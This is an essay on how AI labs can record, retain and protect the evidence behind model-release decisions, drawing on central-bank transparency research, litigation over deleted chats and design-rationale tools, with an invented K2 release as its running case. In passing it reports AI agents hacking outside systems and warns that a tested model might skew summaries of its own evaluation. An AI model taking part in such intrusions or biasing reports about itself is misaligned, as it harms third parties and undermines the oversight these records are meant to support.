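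Greenspan's leadership may explain the change in the committee's discussions. Gardner and Woolley (2017) examined transcripts from 1978 to 2007 in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* and concluded that leadership had affected the committee's deliberations more than transparency had. Hansen and colleagues estimated how likely the average member was to dissent and found no clear change. The Federal Reserve's experience is therefore strong evidence that publication makes meetings more scripted, but weaker evidence that it stops people disagreeing.

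Members may also have taken their disagreements elsewhere. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to private discussions before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described meetings that the Washington governors held the day before the full committee met. In a passage that Swank and colleagues quote, he called these earlier meetings "a much truer give-and-take". The presidents of the regional reserve banks, who also belong to the committee, did not attend them.

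If debate had moved to these meetings, disagreement in the full committee should have fallen mostly among the governors, and it did. Spoken disagreements fell from 17 to 5 among the governors and from 31 to 22 among the voting presidents. But Meyer joined after 1993, so his account can't show that publication caused the earlier meetings. Hansen and colleagues also found stronger effects when they excluded all the governors except Greenspan, which suggests that the presidents became more guarded for other reasons.

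Keeping everything private also has drawbacks. In a theoretical model by Swank and colleagues, experts who want to look competent hide their disagreements from the public, and may even choose a worse policy because it makes them look united. Members of an AI lab's safety committee could do the same if nobody outside ever learned what they had said.

### When having to justify a decision helps

Committee members who expect someone to question them may think harder, or they may only look for answers that are easy to defend. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on these two responses. Researchers typically asked people to make a judgement and told some of them they would have to explain it to someone.

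Lerner and Tetlock found that having to explain one's views to others improved people's thinking only under certain conditions. People were most self-critical if they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and had not revealed its own views. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to move towards it, and those who learned of the audience only after making up their minds tended to defend their decision.

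It also mattered whether the audience would judge how people had decided or how things turned out. Someone who has backed a failing project can't undo the failure, so if others will judge her on the outcome, she has a reason to keep insisting that the project will succeed. She can do well by weighing the evidence and admitting when it changes if they will judge how she decided instead.

This supports judging Hale by how he reached his decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues would, and telling everyone so before the tests begin. It also suggests that it is risky for Ellis to report to people who obviously want to launch. But many participants in these experiments were students with little at stake, and an executive who could lose a large contract may respond differently. Judging people on their process can also encourage them to follow it only for show.

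### Freedom of information in Britain

Since January 2005, people in Britain have been able to request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Critics warned that civil servants would write less down or write more blandly. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London investigated this for a 2010 book, partly by interviewing officials. They found a few cases of this, but little evidence that the Act had generally made records worse. Other influences, such as email and more informal ways of governing, seemed to matter more. Officials also worried about the trouble they could face if they had no record of a decision.

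When the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act in 2012, several senior figures told it that ministers and officials had become more guarded, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that the Act was responsible. The effect is hard to measure because unwritten notes leave no trace, and officials who deliberately kept something off paper may not admit it to a researcher. Still, if the Act had caused most officials to stop writing frank advice, the interviews would probably have produced more examples.

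### Publication, audit and storage

Most of this evidence is about publication, but an AI lab could also show its records only to an auditor, or just store them. Either option would probably worry employees less than publication, though no study has compared all three.

Before 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee knew that staff taped their meetings but believed the tapes would not be kept for long. They still interrupted one another and asked more questions than they did later. People therefore seem able to have a real debate when a recording is used only to write the minutes, although we don't have transcripts of untaped meetings for comparison.

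An auditor is closer than the public to the audience that Lerner and Tetlock found most helpful, since she understands the tests and wants to know how the lab reached its decision. But if she has well-known opinions about AI risk, staff may write what they expect her to approve of.

Employees also can't be sure that records will stay private. The Federal Reserve published conversations that its members had believed nobody would ever read, and jurors in the OpenAI trial saw private texts between Altman and Mira Murati. A lab that promises its staff complete confidentiality may have to break that promise if someone sues, so it should tell them who could see the records.

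Junior evaluators are also in a different position from central bankers. Ellis probably has more to fear from the manager who sets her pay than from a stranger who reads her message in five years, and her manager will see the message whether or not the lab archives it. If K2 later causes harm, a stored copy could protect her by proving she gave the warning.

### Making it safer to object

Delaying outside access to the records is the simplest remedy, but only a partial one. The Federal Reserve's meetings became more scripted even though members knew that nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. Records released after that long would also be of little use to someone overseeing an AI lab, which may have replaced the model by then. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving a supervisor the full record and the public a summary, which would not require such a wait.

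The lab can also record reasons without recording every word. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee meets for two days. According to Hansen and colleagues, members debate freely on the first day and read prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. The researchers consider this a good way to encourage preparation without stifling debate.

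The K2 committee could do something similar in an afternoon. Its members could talk freely for an hour without a record, then each write down what they recommend and why. The most important exchange might then go unrecorded. To reduce that risk, the lab could require members to record any fact, estimate or promise that influenced their advice, such as Park's estimate that the remaining attempts would take five days. Ellis should be there for the free discussion, since Swank and colleagues warn that a committee may decide with less information if some members settle the matter before the others arrive.

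How the chair runs the meeting may matter as much as which records the lab keeps. Greenspan presented his proposal first and then asked the others for their views. An AI lab's committee could instead collect members' written views before the chair gives an opinion, so that nobody knows which answer the chair prefers.

It may also help to hear from people who don't vote. Meade (2005) found that in the Federal Reserve's meetings from 1989 to 1997, non-voting members voiced disagreement 19.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% for voters. This may be because non-voters did not have to follow their words with a public vote. But all the non-voters were regional presidents, who may have been more independent of Chairman Greenspan.

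Hiding names is more useful when people are less biased. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* describes a trade-off in which openness can restrain biased committee members but loses some information. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, which combines theory with an experiment, public votes led to better decisions when members had a large bias, while secret votes did better otherwise.

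A lab could therefore name the executive who approves a release, since he may have strong commercial reasons to go ahead, and conceal junior objectors' names from everyone who doesn't need them. This is an extrapolation, because writing a warning differs from casting a vote. Concealing names may not work in a small team. If only three people read K2's transcripts, Hale could easily guess who objected. An auditor must also be able to question the objector, so someone outside her management chain, such as an internal auditor, should keep a list of the names.

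Even then, some people won't object in a committee, so they need another way to raise doubts. A lab could let an evaluator speak in confidence to an internal auditor or a director about doubts that don't qualify under its whistleblowing rules. An outside assessor could also hear them, unless its contract requires it to tell the company, as Apollo's sometimes does.

Whichever channel Ellis uses, other evaluators will watch what happens to her. A year after the K2 release, an internal auditor could compare the pay, promotions and assignments of people who had objected to releases with those of similar colleagues. There would usually be too few cases to prove retaliation, but if Ellis had been moved off hacking tests the month after her warning, the auditor could ask Park why.

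## Which records may be deleted or withheld, and which must be preserved?

Most companies delete chat, email and old drafts on a schedule, and American law generally lets them. A lab could therefore delete chat after 90 days, unless a law requires it to keep a particular record or it has reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

### When routine deletion must stop

In American federal courts, a company must begin a legal hold once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anybody sues. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), Laura Zubulake had filed a discrimination complaint against the bank UBS in August 2001, but the judge decided that UBS should have started preserving relevant emails in April, because almost everyone who dealt with her already thought she might sue. Her colleagues had labelled some April emails as privileged legal communications although no lawyer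 received them, and the label helped to show that they expected a dispute.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's duty to preserve its records probably began no later than 20 July 2026, when responders linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A hold issued then could not have recovered messages that were already deleted. OpenAI has not published how long it keeps staff chat, but if it deleted messages after 30 days, it would have deleted anything its staff wrote there about the message board on 26 May almost four weeks before 20 July, probably lawfully.

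Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if a company should have kept the information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only if there is proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

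Suppose a hospital sues the K2 lab over a hacking attack, and the lab forgets to switch off automatic deletion and loses Ellis's warning. If Park still has a copy, the rule imposes no penalty. If no copy survives, the judge might let the hospital tell jurors about the missing message. If Park let the message expire on purpose, the judge could tell jurors to assume it would have hurt the lab's case.

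OpenAI is in a dispute of this kind over its users' chats. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), led by the New York Times, accused it of deleting or compressing billions of ChatGPT conversations and of continuing to delete some after a court ordered it to preserve them. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million conversations and to tell jurors about the deletions. OpenAI denies violating the order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The judge does not seem to have ruled yet.

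### Google's self-deleting chats

For years, Google's chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone in the conversation switched the history on. After Epic Games sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google told employees under the legal hold to switch history on if they discussed relevant subjects, but it did not change the default or check whether they obeyed. Some ignored the instruction. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google could have changed the setting itself for all 383 employees covered by the hold.

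The same chats came up in two antitrust cases that the US government brought against Google.

| Case | The judge's view of the missing chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Google, on the app store | Donato found that Google intended to keep evidence from its opponents | He made Google pay their legal costs in the dispute over the chats and told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google. They found for Epic in December 2023 |
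| United States v. Google, on search | Amit Mehta criticised the lengths to which Google went to avoid a paper trail | No penalty. He ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly |
| United States v. Google, on advertising technology | Leonie Brinkema thought Google's conduct might well deserve a penalty | No penalty. She ruled mostly against Google in April 2025 |

The judges responded differently mainly because only Donato had a jury, which needed to know how to treat the missing chats. Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves and found enough surviving evidence to rule against Google, so a presumption about the chats would have changed little. Mehta warned that a company that leaves its employees to identify and save evidence does so at its own peril.

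In 2023 Google began saving the chats of employees under legal holds and stopped letting them turn chat history off. An AI lab should do the same from the first day of a hold, because evaluators in the middle of testing a model will easily forget to change a setting, and an executive whose decision is under investigation has a reason to leave the history off.

### What a lawyer's presence protects

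According to a 2022 Justice Department complaint, Google also taught employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails and ask for advice, and often the lawyer never replied. Brinkema criticized Google for misusing privilege as well as for the chats.

Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Investigators can still seek the underlying facts, even if someone has told them to a lawyer. For K2, an American court would probably treat the messages like this.

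| Communication | Privileged? |
|---|---|
| Ellis tells Park that the score is misleading and copies in a lawyer | Almost certainly not, because she is giving Park a technical opinion |
| Park privately asks the lawyer whether the lab can legally describe K2 as "below threshold" | Probably |
| The lawyer replies with the legal risks | Yes, if the lab keeps the reply confidential |
| The lawyer tells the committee that the Arden contract is worth winning | Probably not, because this is business advice |
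| The evaluation log shows 114 tasks solved | No, and attaching it to an email to the lawyer would not change that |

The copyright suits against OpenAI have tested these limits on real messages. In 2018, an employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis, and OpenAI used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI deleted the two datasets containing the books in mid-2022, before anyone had sued, and authors who later sued wanted to know why.

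OpenAI withheld an entire Slack conversation about the deletion. On 1 October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce it (ruling quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion*, 2025). Most of the messages contained no request for legal advice. The only lawyer who contributed was Jason Kwon, and all he did was rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". When OpenAI (2025) objected to her next ruling that December, it accepted that the messages it had produced under the October order were not privileged.

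The next ruling, on 24 November, concerned OpenAI's communications with its lawyers about why it deleted the books. OpenAI had first told the authors that it deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", then withdrew that statement and claimed that all its reasons were privileged. Wang held that OpenAI had given up its privilege by changing its position and by denying that it had wilfully infringed copyright.

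On review, Judge Sidney Stein said at a hearing in January 2026 that OpenAI's shifting stance was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, sided with OpenAI and set Wang's ruling aside. He reasoned that the remark about non-use had revealed no legal advice, and that a company can deny wilful infringement without relying on what its lawyers told it. He also agreed with Wang that the authors had not shown that the communications furthered a crime or fraud.

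Stein's decision did not change the Slack order. A lab therefore can't shield a discussion among engineers by adding a lawyer to the channel, but it can withhold real legal advice, even about a decision that outsiders want explained. It must still answer questions about the facts. OpenAI's witness said who was involved in the deletion and when they decided on it. Stein called it improper for the company's lawyer to stop the witness from answering a question about unprivileged facts.

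Labs can record legal advice separately from the decisions based on it. For example, if lawyers advise that a model needs no safety review, the lab can keep their analysis private and have an executive sign a one-line exemption that colleagues and investigators may read.

A lab also can't delete privileged documents during a legal hold. It has to list the documents it withholds so that its opponents can challenge its claims of privilege, and OpenAI's Slack conversation was item 14 on such a list. Protection may be weaker in the EU, whose highest court ruled in 2010 that privilege does not cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers in competition investigations. No court has decided whether the AI Office could rely on that ruling.

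### Who is asking for the records now

Forty-two state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, according to Lyn (2026), who cites the Wall Street Journal. They want documents on advertising, health data, children and older people, deep learning models, models' tendency to flatter users, and company policies. Much of this has little to do with release decisions, but the subpoena could easily cover an evaluator's warning about flattery.

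On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand runs to 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC could use this material to compare what employees knew about a safeguard with what the company told its customers.

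On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic by early November. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) points out that an investigation is not an accusation of breaking the law, and reports that this one includes METR. Outside evaluators therefore need a plan for their own notes, which may contain warnings that the lab has lost.

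OpenAI and Anthropic must now preserve whatever these demands cover. Labs that have received nothing should consider doing the same, because the FTC has said it will send more. Congress may also demand records. Democrats take control of both chambers, and the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Congressional committees have long claimed that they don't have to respect attorney-client privilege, so a lab might find it harder to withhold legal advice from them than from a court.

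### Dangerous details, personal data and trade secrets

The best reason for a lab to restrict a record is that it could help someone cause harm. If a model correctly explains how to fix a failed step in making a pathogen, the transcript may be as dangerous as the model. The safety committee needs to know that the explanation was correct and how much it would help a novice, but most members don't need to read it.

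Evaluation transcripts may also contain personal data, especially if the lab tests a model on real users' conversations. European law limits how long a company may keep such data, but a lawsuit may require the company to keep data that its privacy policy says it will delete. In 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, including those that users wanted deleted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Stein refused in June to reconsider the order. An agreement in October ended the obligation to preserve outputs indefinitely.

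The law firm Duane Morris concludes in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as an excuse for deleting evidence. It advises companies to separate or anonymise the data instead. A lab could replace users' names with codes soon after a test, which would rarely make the result harder to understand.

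Courts can protect trade secrets by controlling how people read them. In the same litigation, OpenAI let the plaintiffs inspect its training data only on laptops it supplied, in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs complained that this made their work slow and expensive, but they were able to search the data.

A lab can prepare for all three problems by moving the sensitive material into a restricted annex and keeping the decision and its reasons in the main record. Suppose the K2 lab had also tested whether the model could help with dangerous biology.

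| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Result, main record | K2 correctly diagnosed 7 of 10 laboratory faults. Two virologists thought this would help a trained student but not a beginner |
| Objection, main record | Okafor (virologist): "All ten faults are in textbooks. We haven't learned whether it can handle unusual ones." |
| Contents of Annex B | Prompts, K2's answers and the virologists' notes |
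| Reason for restriction | Practical instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen |
| Keeper | Head of biosecurity, on a computer with no network connection |
| Readers | Two named evaluators and the outside assessor; anyone else needs the keeper's written permission |
| Check | Fingerprint of the annex, stored in the main record |

A director can understand Okafor's objection without learning how to fix any of the ten faults. An investigator with the right to open the annex can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the annex since the decision.

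The lab should keep objections in the main record whenever it can. Otherwise, an executive could hide an awkward warning by classifying it as dangerous. If Okafor could not explain her doubt without revealing a technique, she should approve the wording of the safe summary herself. A subpoena can still cover material in the annex, but the lab could ask a judge to let only a qualified expert read it.

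### Do records expose a lab or defend it?

Lawyers who prefer short retention periods have a serious argument. If K2 caused harm, a plaintiff could read Ellis's warning to the jury as evidence that the lab knew. Lyn reports that a Florida lawsuit already accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing an unsafe product and ignoring warnings.

An offhand remark can also hurt a company in court years later. Court filings unsealed in September 2026 showed that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, had written that the company's products were "largely substitutive, period" for publishers' work. In Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, the privacy expert Alan Chapell predicts that the remark will probably destroy OpenAI's argument that its use of news articles was fair use. Other legal experts told Digiday that the documents were damaging but not decisive.

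However, a lab that has deleted its records may find it hard to explain itself. To keep its lawyers' communications private, OpenAI told Stein that it would not argue at trial that it believed its use of the books was legal. If a lab's only explanation for releasing a model is in its lawyers' emails, it may face a similar choice between disclosing the emails and not giving that explanation. The lab could show jurors Hale's decision record without disclosing any legal advice, because he wrote it for business reasons and in his own words.

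*Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) complains that AI companies lose whether they keep pirated books or delete them. Another judge had faulted Anthropic for keeping such books permanently, while Magistrate Judge Wang thought OpenAI's deletion of them could be evidence of wilful infringement. The problem is less severe for safety records, because storing a memo about a test score is normally legal, whereas storing a pirated book may itself break the law.

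Nobody seems to have counted how often old safety records help or hurt the companies that keep them. Lawfully deleting evaluators' messages might well help a lab in court if it had ignored the evaluators, but a lab that had taken them seriously would lose its best evidence. Since no lab can know when it releases a model which lawsuits will follow, one that intends to act carefully has more to gain from keeping the records.

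### A retention schedule for AI models

The schedule below is a proposal based on the cases and laws described so far, not a published standard. It bases the retention period for the most important records on a model's deployed life, which begins when employees first use the model for real work and ends when the lab has withdrawn it everywhere.

| Material | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
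| Decision file: test plan, changes, results, warnings, advice, dissent, approval and board papers | Deployed life plus five years, or ten years from release if that is longer | Harm may appear late, and the European Code requires ten years for some of this material |
| Logs of the tests cited in the file, and the exact version of the model tested | As long as the decision file | A later reader may need to repeat a test |
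| Transcripts of other tests | Two years | Anthropic took at least six months to discover its January break-in |
| Messages in evaluation, committee and incident channels | Two years; move those that bear on a decision into the file | The importance of a warning may not be obvious at first |
| Other staff chat | The company's normal period | Most of it is irrelevant |
| Restricted annexes | As long as the decision file, with a yearly review of who can read them | The decision may depend on them |
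| Names and contact details in test transcripts | Until the lab no longer needs them to understand the test | They rarely affect the result |
| Unsent drafts and private notes | The author may delete them | Evaluators need room to make mistakes |

If the lab released K2 on 12 March 2027 and withdrew it two years later, five more years would end in March 2034, but the ten-year minimum would require the lab to keep the file until March 2037. If a newer model's approval relied on K2's test results, the lab would keep K2's file for as long as it kept the newer model's.

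For a model that never leaves the lab, such as the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare site, the five years would run from its last internal use. If the lab has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw every copy, so it should keep the decision file indefinitely.

A legal hold overrides every retention period in the table. The legal department should be able to suspend deletion across the company with one instruction, and only someone who had no part in the decisions under investigation should be able to lift the hold. When the lab deletes an expired file, it should keep a short note of what it deleted, when, under which rule and who approved it. Otherwise, an investigator in 2038 could not tell whether K2's file was deleted on schedule or in the week after an accident.

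## How can records be kept without slowing the evaluations?

Somebody has to write the decision file that a lab keeps for ten years, and the evaluators who know most about a test have little to gain from writing it. In the invented K2 release, Ellis might spend 15 minutes writing down why a score is misleading. That could save an investigator a day's work in 2031, but it leaves Ellis less time to test the model.

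Software engineers have struggled with this since the 1980s, when researchers began building tools to record why designers made their choices. In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) describe the "capture problem" of how to collect good explanations without disrupting the work or hiring people just to write them down. They doubt that any designer will write careful explanations solely to help a stranger with an unknown task years later.

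The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin studied groupware, software that people use to work together. In *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, he argued that many expensive groupware failures happened because developers had not understood what groups need, rather than for technical reasons. One recurring mistake was to give some people extra work while others got the benefit.

In *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, Duckert and Bjørn (2024) observed two companies and described groupware as essential infrastructure that people use every day. An AI lab can therefore draw many of its records from tools evaluators already use, such as chat, calendars and shared documents. But evaluators still have to write down their reasons, because software can't supply them.

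### What engineers learned from recording their reasons

One early tool, gIBIS, used a method devised by the design theorist Horst Rittel. People split a discussion into issues, possible answers, and arguments for or against each answer, and the software drew these as a linked map. For K2, the issue might be "Should we release before finishing the missing attempts?" One answer would be to wait, supported by Grant's argument that nobody had tested the filter.

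Jeff Conklin and K. C. Burgess Yakemovic reported in 1991 on a field study of this approach at the computer company NCR. Buckingham Shum and colleagues call it a "limited success", but the results were good enough for Conklin and others to launch a commercial version called QuestMap. CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems* reports one case of people using QuestMap continuously for at least nine years. But such cases were rare, and QuestMap was no longer available by 2005.

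These tools took a lot of effort to use. A study of software designers learning a similar method on paper found that they had to do four things at once: separate ideas that someone had expressed together, classify each one, give it a short name, and link it to the others. Evaluators trying to work out whether a model can hack a defended network have little attention to spare for this.

Filming every meeting takes almost no effort, but Buckingham Shum and colleagues point out that the recordings would not make a useful archive, because someone would still have to find the part that matters.

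Compendium, a tool for recording discussions, is useful during the meeting itself. A trained facilitator maps the discussion on a screen that everyone can see, so participants can correct misunderstandings immediately. Its developers found that people became unhappy when the facilitator left out their contributions, because a point on the screen was harder to ignore when the group made its decision. By 2005, people had used Compendium on more than 100 projects. But much of the evidence for it is anecdotal and comes from its developers, and not everyone who took the two-day course went on to use it at work.

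Writing out an argument can also help the writer find a mistake. In an example the researchers constructed, an analyst tries to show that a personnel system gives data only to human-resources staff. She can't complete the argument because nothing in the design checks who the users are, so she adds a login and an access check. An evaluator might similarly find a gap in her test by trying to explain why a score is reliable.

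Michael Nygard proposed a much simpler document for software teams, the architecture decision record, in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record covers one important decision in one or two pages. It has a title and a status, such as "accepted", and describes the circumstances, the decision, and its consequences, including the bad ones. The team stores it with the code. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

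Nygard's evidence was encouraging but slight. His colleagues had used the format for about three months. Six to ten developers had joined projects that used it in that time, and all of them said they appreciated the background it gave them. Runde and Keeling, who worked together at IBM, describe what can happen without such records. Runde spent his first two months there chasing people by Slack, email and phone to find out what the team could and couldn't build. Their account shows how much time people can lose when explanations are missing, but not how much of it short records would have saved.

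The article *Architecture Decision Record* recommends keeping each record to a single page, with links to any supporting material, and suggests that short decision records may be useful outside software too. None of this research took place at an AI lab, but it suggests that evaluators are more likely to keep records that are short and useful to their own team. For example, if Park has to design the tests for K2's successor, he will want to know why he set the threshold at 60%.

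### A system that requires little writing

The system below is a proposal based on these lessons and on the failures at OpenAI and NASA. No lab has tested it.

Software keeps most of the records. When an evaluator starts a test, the testing software saves the prompts, responses, scores and settings, along with the model's exact version, the time and the evaluator's name. Evaluators benefit from these logs immediately because they need them to find faults in their own tests. The document system saves every edit. Slides for the board go into the decision file automatically, and the committee's calendar lists the meetings to check against the notes.

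The lab requires people to write only when certain events, or triggers, occur.

| Trigger | How the lab notices it | Who writes |
|---|---|---|
| A score comes close to a threshold | Software checks whether the 95% interval includes the threshold | Evaluation lead |
| Someone shortens or changes a test | Software compares the settings with the test plan | Whoever agreed to the change |
| Someone objects | The objector flags the message | The objector; the original message may be enough |
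| A leader departs from the committee's advice | The records officer compares the approval with the recommendation | The leader |
| Staff let a test continue after a security alert | The alert system opens an entry | Whoever decides that it can continue |

The first trigger would have applied in the earlier fictional release, where the model solved 24 of 50 tasks (48%) and the threshold was 30 (60%). With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 62%, which includes the threshold. The evaluation lead would have had to explain how close the model might be to the threshold, and would have found it hard to leave out the eight unfinished tasks.

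The last trigger is included because the other four don't clearly cover the on-call advice at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to let a test continue. Any list will miss something, so evaluators should also be free to add an entry whenever they think one is necessary.

Each entry fits on one page and is usually much shorter. Here is how Park might have recorded the change to K2's test.

| Field | Park's entry, 4 March |
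|---|---|
| What changed | One attempt at each hacking task instead of three |
| Reason | Moss (product) wants to launch a week earlier. I agreed |
| What this could affect | K2 will probably score lower than it would have under the plan. If we still compare the score with 60%, K2 may look less capable than it is |
| Who needs to know | Ellis; Novak, as committee chair |
| Status | Open until we finish the other attempts |
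| Links | Test plan; messages with Moss |

The software could fill in the first and last fields. The third field is a version of Nygard's "consequences", and Park could hardly have completed it honestly without noticing the problem that Ellis raised four days later. He might then have insisted on a longer test, or at least warned the committee not to rely on the threshold.

People will still make decisions in chat and on calls. Anyone who relies on one of these decisions must record it within a day, or before acting on it if that is sooner. One command can copy a chat message and its replies into the record, along with who wrote them and when. After a call, the person relying on the advice sends a two-sentence message to the person who gave it: "You told me K2 needs no further review because it is only going to existing customers. Is that right?" The message and the reply both go into the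 record. If the other person doesn't answer, the record shows that the advice is unconfirmed.

Finally, the lab names a records officer outside the evaluation team, perhaps someone in compliance, to look for gaps in the records. The officer compares the calendar with the meeting notes, the plan with the log, and the recommendation with the approval, then asks the right person for whatever is missing. The officer can't rewrite anyone's entry. If an evaluator is too busy to answer, the officer marks the gap and testing continues. The leader must see any remaining gaps before making a decision, and a director or internal auditor should receive a list of any that are still unfilled afterward.

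The committee could borrow Compendium's shared screen for the last ten minutes of its meeting, after its members have talked freely. The records officer would type each recommendation, estimate and objection where everyone could read it.

### What the records would cost for K2

Suppose that testing K2 takes 400 hours, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for four weeks. The K2 record contains eight entries between the test plan and Grant's dissent. If each takes 15 minutes, the final decision record takes 60 minutes, and the records officer's check takes 30, the total is:

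8 × 15 + 60 + 30 = 210 minutes, or 3.5 hours

That is about 0.9% of the 400 hours. All these figures are assumptions. The evaluators would write only five of the eight entries, so their share would be 75 minutes, or about 0.3%. Novak, Grant, Hale and the records officer would do the rest.

The estimate depends on several conditions that a real lab might not meet.

| If this changes | Total time | Share of evaluation hours |
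|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 hours | 0.9% |
| Ten people each spend 20 minutes reading the file | 6.8 hours | 1.7% |
| Lawyers spend 45 minutes reviewing each entry | 9.5 hours | 2.4% |
| Staff write 60 entries instead of eight | 16.5 hours | 4.1% |
| An evaluator spends two days assembling the logs by hand | 19.5 hours | 4.9% |
| The whole evaluation takes only 40 hours | 3.5 hours | 8.8% |
| Staff write 60 entries and lawyers review each one | 61.5 hours | 15.4% |

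The greatest risk of delay comes from having too many events trigger a record and too many people review it. A nervous lab could easily add more of both after an incident. Legal review would not make most entries privileged, so evaluators should ask a lawyer only when they have a legal question.

Short evaluations need fewer entries. If the lab spends 40 hours retesting K2 after a small update, it could reuse the original plan and spend 15 minutes on an entry about what changed and 15 minutes on a decision record. A 15-minute check would bring the total to 45 minutes, or 1.9% of the retesting time.

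The estimate doesn't include the time needed to build the system. If the automatic logging took 200 hours to set up and the lab used it for 20 releases, setup would add ten hours to each release. Many of these tools probably exist already, since labs need them to run tests, but connecting them to a decision file could take weeks.

Delays may matter more than the hours spent keeping records. Hale approved K2 the day after Grant objected. If lawyers had taken two days to clear the objection, Hale would have had to delay the release or decide without reading what she wrote. People should therefore be able to file an entry immediately and correct it later. A release should wait only for the decision record, because if Hale writes his reasons afterwards, they may not be his real ones.

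### Can AI write the notes?

An AI system can draft notes of a meeting within minutes, which would save the records officer some typing, but the notes are hard to check unless somebody records the discussion. The AI agents that analysed the Hugging Face transcripts for METR and Redwood sometimes missed or invented things, and the researchers could check the agents' work against the original data. Those agents were studying logs, not meetings, so we can't infer from their errors how often AI-written minutes are wrong.

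Small omissions may be the hardest mistakes to notice. Suppose Park tells the K2 committee, "Five days, if nobody else takes the computers", and the AI system writes, "Park confirmed that the remaining attempts will take five days." The number is correct, but the condition is missing. If Hale extends the deadline the next day because another project needs the computers, a reader of the notes would think that nobody had foreseen the delay.

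Even a fairly reliable system would often leave something out. If a meeting contains 20 important points and the system has a 95% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of capturing all 20. A lab could measure its own system by comparing the AI-written notes of ten meetings with the participants' corrected versions and counting the lost objections, altered numbers and missing conditions.

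Each speaker should confirm the notes of what they said. Ellis confirms her warning, Grant her objection, Hale his reasons, and Novak the committee's recommendation and its conditions. One person's approval of the whole document isn't enough. Park, for example, approved the AI-written summary "Cyber: below threshold", which Ellis would probably have rejected. Until the speakers respond, the notes should be labeled "unconfirmed AI draft", and nobody should treat silence as agreement.

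People reading a smooth summary can also forget what it omits. Before seeing the draft, each member could write one line naming the point they most want recorded. The records officer could then check that the draft includes all these points. This would take each member about a minute and would help keep the objections members care about most from being left out.

The lab should not use the model being tested to summarise the test results. Some models may be able to recognise that the summary will affect their release, and even an accidental error in the model's favour would be hard to tell from a deliberate one.

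An AI notetaker usually needs a recording or a transcript, which could make committee members more guarded. A lab could switch the notetaker on only at the end of a meeting, when members state their recommendations. The lab could then delete the recording once everyone has confirmed the notes, unless a legal hold applies.

### Keeping everything or keeping a selection

When software does the copying, a lab might save every message and let investigators search them later. Storage would be cheap. If testing K2 produced 3,000 messages averaging 500 bytes each, the text would take up about 1.5 megabytes, less than many photographs. Test transcripts take up much more space, but storing them is still likely to cost far less than paying people to read them.

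An investigator would need 25 hours to read the 3,000 messages at 30 seconds each, but perhaps 20 minutes to read the K2 decision record. If a lawsuit covered the messages, a lawyer who spent a minute on each would need 50 hours, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed $400 an hour. Every extra message also gives an opposing lawyer more to use.

Keyword search helps only if the investigator knows which words people used. A search for "threshold" would find Ellis's warning but miss a manager's reply of "looks fine, ship it". AI systems can search by meaning, but they may miss or misread messages, as they do when they write notes.

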